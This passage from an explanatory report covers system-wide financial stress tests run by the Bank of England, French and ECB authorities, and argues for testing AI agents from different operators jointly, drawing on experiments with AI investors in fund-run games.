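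Repo also affected the outcome. In a repo loan, the borrower gets slightly less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. A fund that borrows £98 against a £100 gilt has a haircut of 2 per cent, and if the haircut doubles, the fund has to find another £2. Many banks said they would raise their haircuts on gilts within days, often to double the starting level. The non-banks in the exercise could absorb this without cutting their positions much. Banks also renewed nearly all existing loans, although few would lend more.

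When the Bank asked about a 15 per cent cut in lending, the banks said hedge funds would lose the most funding, equivalent to about 30 per cent of the sector's gilt repo borrowing, and LDI funds would also lose a large amount. Many LDI managers said they would have to sell the gilts behind any loan that a bank refused to renew. The calm result for gilts therefore depended on at least three other things: working derivatives markets, banks that kept lending, and pension schemes that delivered £16.5 billion on time.

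### The corporate bond market did not hold

Sterling corporate bonds came under selling pressure from several sources in the same few days. Pension schemes sold to raise money for LDI funds. Insurers sold to rebuild their cash or to get rid of bonds that rating agencies might downgrade. Banks sold to stay further below their own risk limits, and other investors withdrew money from bond funds. Sell orders for investment-grade bonds, which have higher credit ratings, came to about £7.5 billion.

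Market makers were willing to hold about £4 billion of these bonds in total, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that. About £1 billion of the bonds changes hands on a typical day. Once the banks had bought what they were willing to hold, about £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer. The Bank of England calls this a "jump to illiquidity", in which a market that was working normally changes within days into one where firms can sell only at a much lower price.

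Lower prices did little to attract buyers or discourage sellers, as they normally would. LDI managers said they had almost no freedom to depart from the agreed list of assets. The insurers wanted to get rid of particular bonds, and the banks thought hedging the bonds would cost more than selling them. Potential buyers expected to need weeks or even months to act. Many investors delegate their money to managers who aren't allowed to buy assets just because they have become cheap. Few funds keep spare cash for such purchases, because it lowers their returns in normal times, and those that would borrow to buy could not count on getting a loan. Buyers also have to study each company before lending to it, and they don't want to buy while prices are still falling.

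In the second round, with prices lower still, most banks cut the amount they would hold by at least a fifth. A few kept it the same or increased it, so the total fell only slightly, but the three largest buyers made up an even larger share of it. Insurers and pension schemes began to buy a little in the second week. About £2 billion of sell orders still had no buyer.

| | Gilts | Sterling investment-grade corporate bonds |
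|---|---|---|
| Sell orders | about £4.7 billion, from non-banks | about £7.5 billion, including banks' own sales |
| What market makers would take | more than they were offered (70% used) | about £4 billion, all used |
| Other buyers | banks for their own account, hedge funds | a few insurers and pension schemes, from the second week |
| Outcome | prices stabilize after the initial fall | £3 billion unsold in round 1, £2 billion in round 2 |

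The exercise also drew attention to the market for asset-backed securities, which the Bank had not planned to study. Pension schemes expected to raise about £5 billion from funds that hold these securities, which would lead the funds to sell perhaps £2.5 billion of sterling securities. Pension schemes are among the main investors in these funds, so the usual buyers might be selling. The Bank has little data on this market and analysed it in less detail than the others. It notes that the market coped reasonably well with similar sales in September 2022.

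A two-week disruption would probably have little effect on companies, because most arrange their borrowing months ahead. The Bank was more concerned about a disruption that lasted longer or kept recurring, since investors would then demand higher returns for holding sterling corporate bonds.

Separate surveys could have found parts of this chain. A survey of LDI funds would have revealed the £16.5 billion, and a survey of pension schemes would have shown which assets they planned to sell. Neither result is alarming until someone adds the sales by insurers and banks over the same days and compares the total with the £4 billion that market makers would hold. The Bank could add the firms' answers together because they all covered the same ten days from the same starting date. The Bank believes it could not have seen many of the results by studying one sector at a time.

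### No spiral, after one updated round

The Bank of England looked for a spiral in corporate bonds like the one in gilts in September 2022 and did not find one. Lower prices force some firms to sell slightly more. For example, a pension scheme that needs £90 million in cash must sell bonds with a face value of £90 million at a price of 100, but £100 million at a price of 90. A spiral also requires the fall in price to create new needs for cash, and participants reported no significant ones. When prices fell further in the second round, total sell orders dropped by about £0.2 billion. The feedback gain from lower corporate bond prices to further forced sales was close to zero over the range the Bank tested.

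Amplification did occur in this market, but in a different way. Most sales were reactions to the initial shock, especially the rise in gilt yields. They pushed corporate bond prices below the scenario's path but did not set off another round of sales.

The reliability of this finding depends on the number of rounds. To know where a market ends up, an authority would have to give participants the new prices, work out how their new answers change prices, and repeat until the answers stop changing. The Bank updated the scenario once. The ten leveraged funds described earlier, whose feedback gain was 0.8, show how much one update can miss. Prices first fall by 2 per cent, and the funds' answers imply a total fall of 3.6 per cent. If the authority then gives the funds the 3.6 per cent figure, their second answers imply a fall of 4.9 per cent. The linear formula gives a final fall of 10 per cent,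 so two rounds of answers reveal less than half of it.

| Feedback gain | Initial fall | Fall implied by first answers | Fall implied by second answers | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 10% |

After n rounds of answers, the authority has uncovered a share 1 − gⁿ⁺¹ of the final fall. Two rounds uncover about 94 per cent of it if the gain is 0.4, but reaching 95 per cent would take 13 rounds if the gain is 0.8. Two rounds of the SWES took most of a year, because each firm had to model the scenario, agree on its answers internally and discuss them with officials. Participants that responded automatically would remove much of that delay.

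An authority can sometimes avoid the extra rounds by estimating the gain from the first two and extrapolating. In the example, the implied fall grows by 1.6 percentage points after the first answers and by 1.28 after the second, so the gain is 1.28 divided by 1.6, or 0.8. This works only if nothing but the price changes between rounds and the gain stays the same as prices fall. The first condition did not hold in the SWES, because the Bank changed corporate bond spreads, repo conditions and hedging markets together. The second can fail because firms can suddenly start selling once they reach a limit, as the models of leveraged buyers showed.

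£2 billion of bonds remained unsold at the second-round prices, which suggests that the process had not finished. Prices would have had to fall further to clear the market, and the participants had not worked through that fall. The Bank concludes that a spiral like the one in 2022 appears less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. The evidence for a sudden loss of liquidity in corporate bonds is stronger, because the loss appeared in both rounds.

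### The second exercise: private markets

In December 2025, the Bank launched a second SWES, on private markets. Private equity funds buy companies, often largely with borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit some years later. Private credit funds lend to companies directly, as a bank would. Together, the two had grown from about $3 trillion to around $11 trillion worldwide in a decade. In the UK, companies owned by private equity funds account for up to 15 per cent of corporate debt and employ over two million people, about a tenth of all private-sector workers. The Bank notes that private markets in their present form have not yet been through a long recession.

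The 46 participants include 17 managers of private equity and private credit funds, among them Blackstone, KKR and Apollo. The others are 11 banks, 12 institutional investors such as pension schemes and insurers, and six asset managers that invest in loans and bonds. All 46 take part voluntarily. The private fund managers account for around half of private credit lending to companies and about a third of UK leveraged buyouts, which are purchases of companies made largely with borrowed money.

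The scenario lasts five years instead of ten days. Private loans and companies seldom change hands, so investors can't sell them in a panic, and a fund may not revise its valuations for months, so the danger builds up more slowly. When a company has to replace an expiring loan, lenders worried about losses elsewhere may refuse or ask for much more interest. If enough lenders do this at once, companies that could have survived may default, which confirms the lenders' worries.

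The narrative in the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), published on 19 June, begins with a breakdown in global trade that raises energy prices and cuts off supplies of technology components. UK inflation reaches 7 per cent in the first year. In the second, output is 4 per cent below its starting level, the Bank's interest rate peaks at 7 per cent, and companies with weak credit ratings pay around 18 per cent to borrow in sterling. Technology companies are among the worst hit, partly because AI makes investors doubt the future of some software businesses. Several large companies default, and a life insurer that is not taking part in the exercise loses so much on private assets that investors question its survival. In the third year conditions stop getting worse, but many companies have to refinance their debts at the same time.

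The Bank gave the participants around 200 variable paths, five times as many as in the first exercise. It asked what they would do with the companies they own, the loans they have made and the money they have promised to invest. It also wants to know whether one source of finance would replace another. If private credit funds stopped lending, for example, banks or bond investors might lend instead, or might pull back for the same reasons.

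The design again has two rounds, but the feedback will be different. In the first exercise, the Bank used the firms' answers to create a worse scenario. This time, it will tell participants in aggregate how the other firms acted and what those actions would mean for the financial system and the economy. Participants can then revise their plans. A bank that intended to keep lending might change its mind on learning that most other banks would stop, even if no price had moved. But an aggregate can hide important details, for instance that nearly all the remaining lending would come from two banks.

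The narrative describes some reactions in advance. In the second year, lenders to private funds reconsider how much risk they want to take, and many financial institutions look for ways to invest while prices are low, which softens the downturn. Participants may adjust their answers to fit this account, which would make it difficult to tell whether the Bank had discovered a behaviour or suggested it. The Bank does plan to ask under what conditions participants would invest in this way, and whether they would first need to raise money from others.

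On 18 November 2026, Nathanaël Benjamin, who oversees financial stability strategy and risk at the Bank, told a London conference that interim results were close to publication. Tradingcenter.it reported this in *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. The final report is due in early 2027.

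## Mismatched expectations that only a joint exercise can reveal

When Bank of England staff compared firms' answers in the first SWES, they found that some firms were counting on actions that others would not take.

Suppose one participant expects to receive an amount e from another in a crisis, and the other would actually supply a. The mismatch is e − a. For example, a fund with £30 million in cash expects to borrow £40 million from its bank through repo, but the bank would lend it nothing more, so the mismatch is £40 million. If the fund faces a margin call of £50 million, its own test shows £20 million to spare, but in a real crisis it would be £20 million short. The fund's test uses only e, because a depends on the bank's rules and other business, which the fund can't see.

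A participant with resources r and a need for n passes its own test if r plus the help it expects, e, is at least n, but it gets through the crisis only if r plus the help it actually receives, a, is at least n. A mismatch between e and a therefore does no direct harm if the participant's own resources can cover the gap. With £60 million in cash, the fund would meet its margin call without the loan and might never find out that the bank would have refused.

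The sign is reversed for payments a participant has to make. If a firm expects a margin call of e and receives one of a, it has too much cash ready when e − a is positive and too little when it is negative.

### Extra repo that the banks would have refused

More than half of the fund managers in the SWES saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. The banks' answers suggest that over a third of these managers, and therefore more than one in six of all the fund managers, had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Most of the managers who counted on extra repo would also have found most of their banks unwilling to provide it.

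The banks would renew existing repo for almost all participating clients but would lend more to fewer than 20 per cent of them, and to an even smaller share of LDI funds and pension schemes. A fund manager who expected new loans because the banks had renewed old ones would usually have been wrong.

The banks had good reasons to refuse. A hedge fund had just defaulted in the scenario, and they worried that another client might be next. An extra loan that week would earn a little interest but could lead to a large loss. The banks had the money, and many were willing to borrow more from the central bank, but only a few were willing to lend more to clients, probably in part to strengthen those relationships.

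The funds' expectations were reasonable too. In normal times, repo is a routine way to raise cash against gilts, and the participants were among the largest customers in the market. They knew that terms would get worse, and the hedge funds estimated fairly well how much haircuts would rise, but many funds were wrong about whether they could get a repo loan at all.

The French supervisor of banks and insurers, the markets regulator and the central bank say that one reason for their own system-wide exercise is that individually sound institutions can create risk collectively (ACPR, AMF and Banque de France, 2026).

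In the SWES scenario, the mismatch did little damage because the funds wanted only small amounts of extra repo, and a few willing banks could meet most of the demand. Funds that were refused could withdraw from money market funds or use their cash. If funds had needed more cash, one surprised by a refusal might have sold assets as a precaution. An investor who hoped to borrow to buy cheap gilts might have had to stay out of the market. Refusals can therefore add sellers and remove buyers, and both effects increase the feedback gain.

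### Margin forecasts nine times too high

The second large mismatch was about initial margin. Clearing members are the firms, often large banks, that deal directly with a central counterparty for themselves and their clients. The Bank of England asked clearing members and central counterparties to estimate how much initial margin would rise if the shock hit all at once and nobody changed their positions. The median clearing member's estimate was nine times the central counterparty's, and some were more than 20 times as high.

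Central counterparties calculate initial margin with models based on the past several years of price moves. By October 2023 those years included both the dash for cash and the gilt crisis, so margin was already high, and the SWES shock raised it by less than 5 per cent. Clearing members generally expected a rise about as large as in recent crises. From the end of February to mid-March 2020, initial margin at central counterparties worldwide rose by 40 per cent. A firm that expected the same rise again would have overestimated the call at least eightfold, which is close to the median error.

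This was a sensible way to forecast with the information the members had, and it is safer to have too much cash ready than too little. But as the crises of 2020 and 2022 drop out of the data, margin requirements can fall, and a new shock would then raise them by a larger percentage. Firms that use the same method and also rely on recent data could underestimate margin calls when they are largest.

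Funds that reach a central counterparty through a clearing member have to predict both the margin the central counterparty will set and how much the clearing member will multiply it, if at all, before passing it on. Members said they would increase these multipliers in about 15 per cent of their relationships with participating clients. Some non-banks overestimated margin calls by more than the clearing members had.

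### Expectations that no single counterparty could correct

Before the crisis, a fund could in principle have asked its bank about repo, and a clearing member could have asked the central counterparty about margin. Money market fund managers had a harder problem because they had to predict how much cash investors would withdraw. Their assumptions ranged from no net withdrawals to far more than investors had ever withdrawn.

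Part of the difficulty was that the same money could leave money market funds and come back. A pension scheme might withdraw cash to pay its LDI fund, whose manager might then reinvest it in a money market fund. The scheme knows about the withdrawal and the LDI manager knows about the reinvestment, so someone has to combine their answers to tell the money market fund the net effect.

The French exercise, which covers more than 20 institutions, asks firms what they assume about their counterparties, as Banque de France and the Bank of England explain. This gives the authorities a record of those assumptions, so they don't have to infer them from the firms' plans. For the second round, which began in June 2026, the authorities changed the constraints on participants to reflect the total selling pressure from the first round, according to ACPR's *Why conduct an exercise covering the entire financial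 system?* They also asked how credible the firms' plans for renewing their hedges were. ACPR (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the planned date for the final report.

### The same argument for AI agents

The case for testing AI agents jointly depends on agents from different operators relying on one another. For example, a purchasing agent can't complete its task unless a supplier's sales agent accepts the order. But an agent that sorts a company's own invoices may never deal with an outsider, so its operator can test it alone.

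An operator whose agent does depend on outsiders also has to make assumptions about how their agents will behave, even if nobody writes those assumptions down. If the operator tests a purchasing agent against a simulated supplier that always answers within a minute, it assumes that the real supplier will answer as quickly when hundreds of other customers are ordering too.

These assumptions can conflict with one another or with what the other agents would do. The SWES provides evidence of such conflicts in finance, even among experienced firms that deal with one another regularly. That AI agents would have similar conflicts is an inference from that evidence. They might avoid some of them, because an agent can ask another agent for a quote with little effort and so check some assumptions every day. But a quote given on a quiet day doesn't show what the supplier's agent would offer during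 a shortage.

The remaining premise is that the conflict shows up only when operators tell a common organizer what their agents would do (pooled answers) or when the agents act together in a test environment (a joint run). That is too strong, because two operators can sometimes find a mismatch by talking to each other. The premise is much more plausible when the result depends on several operators at once, or when a counterparty won't reveal its limits to a customer but might reveal them to an authority.

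### Three buyers and one fallback supplier

In an invented example, three hospital groups each use an AI agent to buy surgical gloves from the same main supplier. Each group tests what would happen if that supplier failed. Its agent plans to take 80 pallets from a fallback supplier that has 150 in stock. In each test, the hospitals get all the gloves they need, and the fallback supplier has 70 pallets left.

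When the main supplier actually fails, all three agents order at once. They order 240 pallets in total, but only 150 are available, so they are 90 short. Each hospital group did its arithmetic correctly but assumed that e was 80, and the value of a now depends on the other two orders and on how the supplier's agent allocates its stock.

| How the supplier's agent allocates 150 pallets | Group A gets | Group B gets | Group C gets | Combined shortfall |
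|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| In order of arrival (A, B, C) | 80 | 70 | 0 | 90 |
| Existing customers take 90 first, then equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 180 |

The last row adds the supplier's instruction to its agent to put existing customers first, which the hospital groups don't know about. Those customers also need more gloves because the main supplier has failed. They take 90 pallets, leaving 60 for the three hospital groups. Even a group that ordered alone would get only 60 of its 80 pallets. An authority that added up the three groups' plans and compared them with the stock would find a shortfall of 90, half the true figure. To find the rest, it would have to include the supplier's operator in the exercise.

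Pooled answers can also leave out what the agents do once they discover the shortage. Suppose the supplier's agent allocates stock in proportion to orders, with no existing customers to serve first. If group A's agent works this out and orders 240 pallets instead of 80, while the other two still order 80 each, it gets 90 pallets and they get 30 each. If all three agents triple their orders, each gets 50 again, but the supplier receives orders for 720 pallets when the hospitals need only 240. The supplier might then order far too many gloves from its own manufacturer. The operators may not have planned for any of this, so it might be missing from their written answers, but it could show up in a joint run.

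In a recent test, the European Central Bank asked 110 banks to write their own geopolitical scenarios, each severe enough to reduce the bank's capital ratio by at least three percentage points. Boursorama's *Crises géopolitiques* reported that the average ratio fell from 15.5 to 12.1 per cent, and that the banks' planned responses brought it back up to 13.5. Forty per cent of the replies included plans to sell assets or loan portfolios, and 22 per cent included plans to raise capital. The central bank doubted that all these plans were realistic, because they would work less well if many banks tried them at the same time in disrupted markets. The recovery of 1.4 percentage points may therefore depend partly on several banks selling to the same buyers. Because each bank had written a different scenario, the supervisors couldn't simply add up the planned sales and compare the total with what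 buyers would take in one crisis.

### Could an operator simulate the others?

One objection to a joint exercise is that an operator could instead test its agent against copies of the other agents. Many operators may build on the same developer's model, so a hospital group could run four copies of that model, three as the buyers and one as the supplier.

This would work for behaviour that comes mainly from the model. If the copies all choose the same fallback supplier, other buyers may well choose it too, and the hospital group could look for another without waiting for anyone to organize an exercise.

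However, the copies would lack the other operators' instructions, tools and limits. The hospital group can't learn from the model alone how much stock the supplier has or whether the supplier's agent must serve existing customers first. Another buyer might have a contract that guarantees it 80 pallets, or a spending limit that stops its agent after 40. The hospital group can guess these details and run many versions, but its own allocation could be anything from nothing to 80 pallets. That range is useful for deciding how many gloves to keep in reserve, but it doesn't show which outcome to expect.

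The SWES suggests that good internal testing is not enough to fill this gap. Many non-banks routinely ran fairly sophisticated stress tests, but large funds still overestimated their access to repo. They needed to know how each bank would treat them after a hedge fund default, which they could not have learned from a more detailed model of their own portfolios.

An operator could provide some of the missing information by letting others test against a copy of its agent that has the real instructions and limits. Central counterparties already offer clearing members tools for simulating margin calls, and the Bank of England thinks the SWES findings support improving them. A supplier may be less willing to share a copy of its agent, because a customer could use it to find the lowest price the agent would accept. The copy also wouldn't show how many other customers would order on the same day.

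### Could published commitments replace the exercise?

It might be cheaper for operators to publish what their agents will do, or to promise it in a contract. If the fallback supplier sold reservations, for instance, group A could reserve 80 pallets and group B the other 70. Group C would learn that no pallets were left and could find another source long before the main supplier failed. Each group's e would then equal its a.

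The SWES partly supports this view. Expectations matched where the process was simple and transparent. For example, both sides can calculate variation margin from a given price change, and their figures agreed. Expectations also typically matched where firms had agreed their actions in advance, as LDI managers and pension schemes had done. Some insurers had gone further since 2022 and arranged committed funding, meaning a bank has already promised to lend.

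But firms can't turn every expectation into a commitment at a reasonable price. A supplier that guarantees 150 pallets has to keep them in the warehouse, and will charge for it. A bank that promises repo gives up the right to refuse a client that looks weak on the day, and the banks in the SWES wanted to keep that right. They could publish a rule such as "we lend more only to clients we still trust", but a fund couldn't tell from that rule whether it would get the money.

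Commitments can cause problems even when they are reliable. Many pension schemes had agreed on similar lists of assets for their LDI managers to sell, so the managers would have sold similar assets at the same time, adding to the pressure on corporate bonds. Similarly, three hospital groups could each publish an accurate plan to buy 80 pallets from the same supplier, but someone would still have to add up the plans to see the total demand.

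That step doesn't always require a full exercise. After the SWES, The Pensions Regulator intended to explore with the industry whether better data collection could warn schemes when their planned sales were likely to coincide. For the hospital groups, a confidential register of fallback suppliers might reveal that their agents planned to order 240 pallets from a stock of 150. The register would be much cheaper than a joint run, but it would not show whether the agents would triple their orders.

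Good information helps only if firms act on it. Some asset managers in the SWES ran both an LDI portfolio and the money market fund where that portfolio kept its cash, so they could see a withdrawal from both sides. The Bank of England found mixed evidence on how well they used this advantage.

Exercises can also show where a commitment or a change in the rules would help most. Banque de France and the Bank of England report that, after the SWES, participants revised their assumptions about how counterparties would behave. Most of the banks had said they would be more likely to keep lending to funds, or to lend them more, if the repo went through a central counterparty. The Bank of England later used the results to support a discussion paper on expanding central clearing of gilt repo.

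## Whose behaviour is tested: regulators' models, firms' answers or the agents themselves

The Bank of England found the mismatches over repo and margin by asking firms what they would do. Asking is slow, and a test can represent behaviour in other ways. In their report to the G7, Banque de France and the Bank of England distinguish three kinds of exercise. In a top-down exercise, the authority calculates everyone's reactions with its own models. In a bottom-up exercise, the participants work out their own reactions and submit them. A hybrid exercise uses both. With AI agents, an authority could also put the agents themselves into the exercise and observe what they do.

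### Top-down exercises and the ECB's ISA model

A top-down exercise starts from data on what each institution owns and owes, most of which the authority already has. Staff write a rule for how each kind of institution reacts to losses, for example that a fund above its leverage limit sells assets until it is back within the limit. They apply the shock to every balance sheet, use the rules to work out sales and withdrawn loans, lower prices accordingly and pass any losses on to creditors. They then reapply the rules to the updated balance sheets until no further losses or defaults occur.

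The European Central Bank (ECB) uses a model called Interconnected System-wide stress test Analytics (ISA) to trace contagion between individual banks, investment funds and insurers. The ECB has used it to study how climate-related shocks would spread, and the central banks of Germany, Italy and France have built on it.

The great advantage of an authority's own model is speed, because the authority can run it as often as it likes, including in the week after an unexpected event, without asking firms for anything new. This also makes reverse stress tests possible, which start from serious damage to the financial system and search for the combinations of shocks and contagion that could cause it. *Understanding Systemic Risks in the Canadian Financial System* (Bruneau, Clazie-Thomson and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for Canada. The search can take thousands of runs, far more scenarios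 than an authority could ask 50 firms to answer.

Bruneau and colleagues describe systemic risk as the underlying risks multiplied by a contagion factor. A factor of 1 means nothing amplifies the shock, and a factor below 1 means the system absorbs part of it. For the leveraged funds described earlier, a feedback gain of g gives a factor of 1/(1−g), so a gain of 0.8 gives a factor of 5. A top-down model can calculate the factor for many different shocks, but the result depends on the rules that staff chose for the participants.

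Those rules are the main weakness, because staff rarely know each firm's internal limits and use approximations instead. Averaging over firms also tends to hide the few that would react most strongly. Data on cross-border business and private contracts between two firms can be incomplete too.

Many top-down models also do not model the buyers. They estimate from ordinary trading data how far sales lower the price, and assume that outside investors have enough money to buy whatever the institutions sell. This may be acceptable in a model of banks alone, since insurers and funds could be the buyers, but a model of the whole system has few outsiders. Banque de France and the Bank of England add that the price estimates fit reasonably well when sales are about a tenth of what the market can absorb, but may be wrong for larger sales. Some newer models calculate who buys and at what price, but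 they are much harder to build, especially with data on individual firms.

A top-down model could have included the banks' refusal to lend more through repo only if its designers had already suspected it. The Bank of England has since built models of gilt and corporate bond trading that draw on what firms told it in the SWES. They estimate the orders of individual firms in six sectors, and allow for investors withdrawing money from funds because they need cash, want to rebalance their portfolios, or are responding to the fund's poor performance. Officials can now model these firms' behaviour better because they asked the firms about it. They would have much less to start from with AI agents, since there is no long record of how agents from many operators behave in a crisis.

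### Bottom-up exercises and the limits of asking

In a bottom-up exercise, each firm applies the scenario to its own books and reports what it would do. The SWES was largely bottom-up. The authority learns about differences between firms that don't appear in regulatory returns, and it can find plans that are incompatible with each other.

Banque de France, ACPR and AMF's *System-Wide Stress Test Interim Report* (2026) gives an example from insurance. In 2024, EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, tested whether insurers could pay out if very large numbers of customers cancelled their policies. In the scenario, customers withdrew €339 billion from traditional life insurance alone. Every insurer could meet its own needs, but together they planned net sales of €306 billion of assets in one quarter, about 4 per cent of bond trading volume in the European Economic Area. In the baseline, they would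 have bought €93 billion more than they sold. EIOPA could add up the planned sales, but it collected only one round of answers, so it could not see what the insurers would do once those sales had lowered prices.

Asking firms takes a lot of work from both regulators and firms. The French authorities held workshops with participants from March to May 2025, launched their exercise in August and asked for answers by the end of October. The last answers arrived in the first quarter of 2026. The scenario starts from balance sheets on 31 March 2025, so by the second round they were more than a year old.

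Participation is usually voluntary, and foreign firms that matter in a market may stay out. Firms may also check their answers less carefully than they would a mandatory return. Attaching consequences to the answers might make firms more careful, but it would also give them a reason to describe the behaviour their supervisor wants to see. The French authorities promised that the exercise would not affect how they supervise any individual firm. They also keep the answers confidential, partly because revealing a bank's plan to cut a client's credit line could damage its relationship with that client.

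Even an honest and careful answer is a firm's prediction of its own behaviour. Staff write it over weeks, in calm conditions, and the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis may be more frightened or more stubborn than the answer implies. Comparing the answers from both sides of a repo loan can show that a fund misjudged what its bank would do, but not that the bank misjudged its own behaviour.

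### The French hybrid exercise

In the French exercise of 2025–26, firms report their reactions and a model fills in what they can't supply. The participants include all the French banks that regulators class as globally important, insurers with 66 per cent of the French life insurance market, and ten asset management groups that reported on 770 funds with €1.3 trillion of assets. Banque de France leads the work on the model, which represents institutions outside the exercise and abroad, is used to check how participants revalued their assets, and estimates how far the planned sales would lower prices.

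The ECB combined the two approaches differently in an analysis called MaSTER. It took the starting losses from the 2025 EU-wide bank stress test, which rests on the banks' own projections, and used a top-down model to calculate how institutions would react. In the French exercise the firms supply the reactions themselves, so it is better suited to finding out whether their expectations match.

Its scenario lasts ten business days. European share prices end 25 per cent lower, interest rates rise by half a percentage point, and the extra yield on investment-grade corporate bonds rises by 0.7 percentage points. Each move peaks on the third day at 125 per cent of its final size, then partly reverses. This overshoot spreads margin calls more widely, because a firm whose derivatives gain when prices fall has to pay back some of that money when prices rise again.

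Life insurers could wait out a shock this short, so the French authorities added policyholder withdrawals equal to 1 per cent of the insurers' reserves, four-fifths of them in the first week, and a 60 per cent drop in premiums. Participants can't assume any special help from central banks or governments.

The May report to the G7 describes the shock as a 1-in-1,000 event. The more detailed interim report of June gives at least 1 in 500, measured over two-week periods. A year has 26 such periods, so a 1-in-500 event should happen about once in 19 years, and a 1-in-1,000 event about once in 38. The June figure matches the authorities' description of the shock as the worst two weeks in twenty years.

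The authorities based the shock mainly on market data from 2000 to 2024, which cover only about 650 two-week periods. An event this rare should have occurred just once or twice in that time, which is too few cases to measure its size directly. Staff therefore simulated prices with a statistical model in which extreme moves in different markets tend to coincide. They then made the shocks to shares and corporate bonds considerably harsher because they thought the model still understated sudden falls.

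Participants get no explanation for the price moves, such as a war, default or election. The French authorities wanted reactions that follow from each firm's holdings and risk limits, and wanted to avoid arguments about whether a particular story was likely. In a real crisis, too, people often don't know the cause at first. But news can change behaviour. In the SWES, a hedge fund's default was a large part of why banks refused to lend more, so French banks that receive only prices may appear more willing to lend than they would be in a real crisis.

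Participants can see the whole ten-day scenario, but they must also answer as if they were living through it without knowing what comes next. The authorities call this the "fog of crisis". They ask firms to focus on how they would respond and why, and not to calculate the best response to a path they already know. It is difficult to check whether a firm has ignored the recovery after day three.

Each bank reports how it would change haircuts, collateral rules and credit lines for the other participants, and how close its exposure to each is to its internal limits. Staff can then see whether a breach at one firm coincides with tighter terms for another.

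The interim report describes the method but contains no results, so the exercise does not yet provide evidence on whether a shock with no stated cause produces more or less realistic answers.

### Putting the agents into the exercise

An AI agent is software, so its operator can supply a working copy for testing, with the same model, instructions, tools and limits that the agent uses in its normal work. Nobody can copy a bank in this way to see what its treasurer does when margin calls arrive. To run the test, the organizer connects the agents' copies to a simulated market or supplier and applies the shock. The copies' orders change the prices or stock levels that they all see next, and they act again.

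Economists have long simulated markets using computer traders that stand in for people. Anand and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, point out that when the simulated participants are AI agents, researchers instead want to know how the agents themselves decide. A test copy with the operator's own instructions and tools could be almost the same as the agent in use.

An organizer who can observe agents doesn't need to ask them to predict their own behaviour. The fund manager in the SWES had to say how it would react to being refused a repo loan, while an agent can be given the refusal and observed. The French authorities have to ask participants to act under the uncertainty of a crisis, but the organizer of an agent test can impose it by giving the agent only the prices for day one. The organizer can also measure mismatches directly. If a purchasing agent plans to take 80 pallets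 of gloves and the supplier's agent offers it 20, the record contains both figures.

Running agents is also much faster. The SWES took most of a year to run two rounds. Software agents could complete in an afternoon the 13 rounds needed at a feedback gain of 0.8. Alternatively, the organizer could drop rounds and let each agent respond to the latest price.

The largest advantage of testing the agents themselves may be that the test can be repeated. An organizer can reset everything and run the same ten days again, either unchanged or with one difference, such as a lower spending limit for one operator's agents. If the outcome consistently differs when the limit is lower, the limit is the likely cause. An authority running a test with banks can try only a few such variations before the participants lose patience.

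The test has to be run many times, though. If a market breaks down in 5 per cent of runs, a single run will show no breakdown 19 times out of 20. An organizer needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. To tell reliably whether a new limit has cut the share of runs with a breakdown from 10 per cent to 5, the organizer needs more than 400 runs with the limit and as many without it.

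### A run on a fund, with AI investors

*Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests what AI investors do when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. It uses a standard model of a run on a mutual fund, in which each investor either withdraws early or stays until the fund's investment pays off. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a poor price, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

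Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing always pays £1. Staying pays R, the return on the investment, minus 30p multiplied by the share of other investors who withdraw. Whatever the others do, an investor does better to withdraw if R is below £1 and to stay if R is above £1.30. If R is £1.15, staying pays £1.15 if nobody else withdraws and 85p if everybody does. In theory, all investors could then stay or all could withdraw, and the quality of the investment alone doesn't determine which happens.

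The experiment compared two kinds of AI investor. The first were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. They estimate each action's payoff, update the estimate after every result, and mostly choose the action with the higher estimate. These simple algorithms are easy to study, and automated traders already use related methods. The second were large language models, which received a description of the situation and reasoned about it in writing before choosing.

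Both kinds of agent behaved as theory predicts when the investment was clearly bad or clearly good. In between, the Q-learning programs settled on a sharp threshold, all withdrawing below it and all staying above it. This threshold corresponds to the point where staying becomes the safer choice for an investor with no idea what the others will do, which would be £1.15 in the example. The language models' written reasoning contained different predictions about the other investors even when their instructions were identical, so some withdrew and others stayed.

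Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default without changing the average return. Instead of a guaranteed £1.20, the investment might pay £1.33 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. The language models calculated the average and behaved much as before. The Q-learning programs withdrew far too often, even from good investments. After a default, a program sharply lowers its estimate of the return from staying, so it seldom stays again and seldom gets the good results that would correct the estimate.

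The results partly reversed when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate signal of the investment's quality instead of seeing the quality directly. The language models now behaved more alike and withdrew close to the threshold that theory predicts. An investor can infer from its own signal something about what the others have probably seen, which seems to have given the models a common basis for predicting one another. Some Q-learning programs kept withdrawing while others stayed, and too many withdrew overall.

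These findings show the risk of representing AI agents with a single rule in a top-down model. The same fund could face a complete run, a partial one or none, depending on how the agents work and what they can see. The findings also cast doubt on the idea that copies of one model will always herd. Identical language models sometimes disagreed in this game, and more uncertainty about the investment made them more alike.

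However, this was one team's experiment in a simple game with two possible actions. The team set up all the investors and wrote all the instructions, so the experiment tested interactions among many AI investors under one experimenter. It left out the differences between operators that a joint exercise would need to include.

### Shared errors and first offers

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design tended to make more similar errors, but the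 larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

An authority therefore can't assume that agents are independent just because their operators bought models from different companies. But the models in this study answered separately, so it measures correlated behaviour and provides no estimate of the feedback gain. Its questions also had one right answer, while the right choice in the fund game depends on what others do. That may be why the study found so much agreement and the fund experiment found disagreement among copies of a model.

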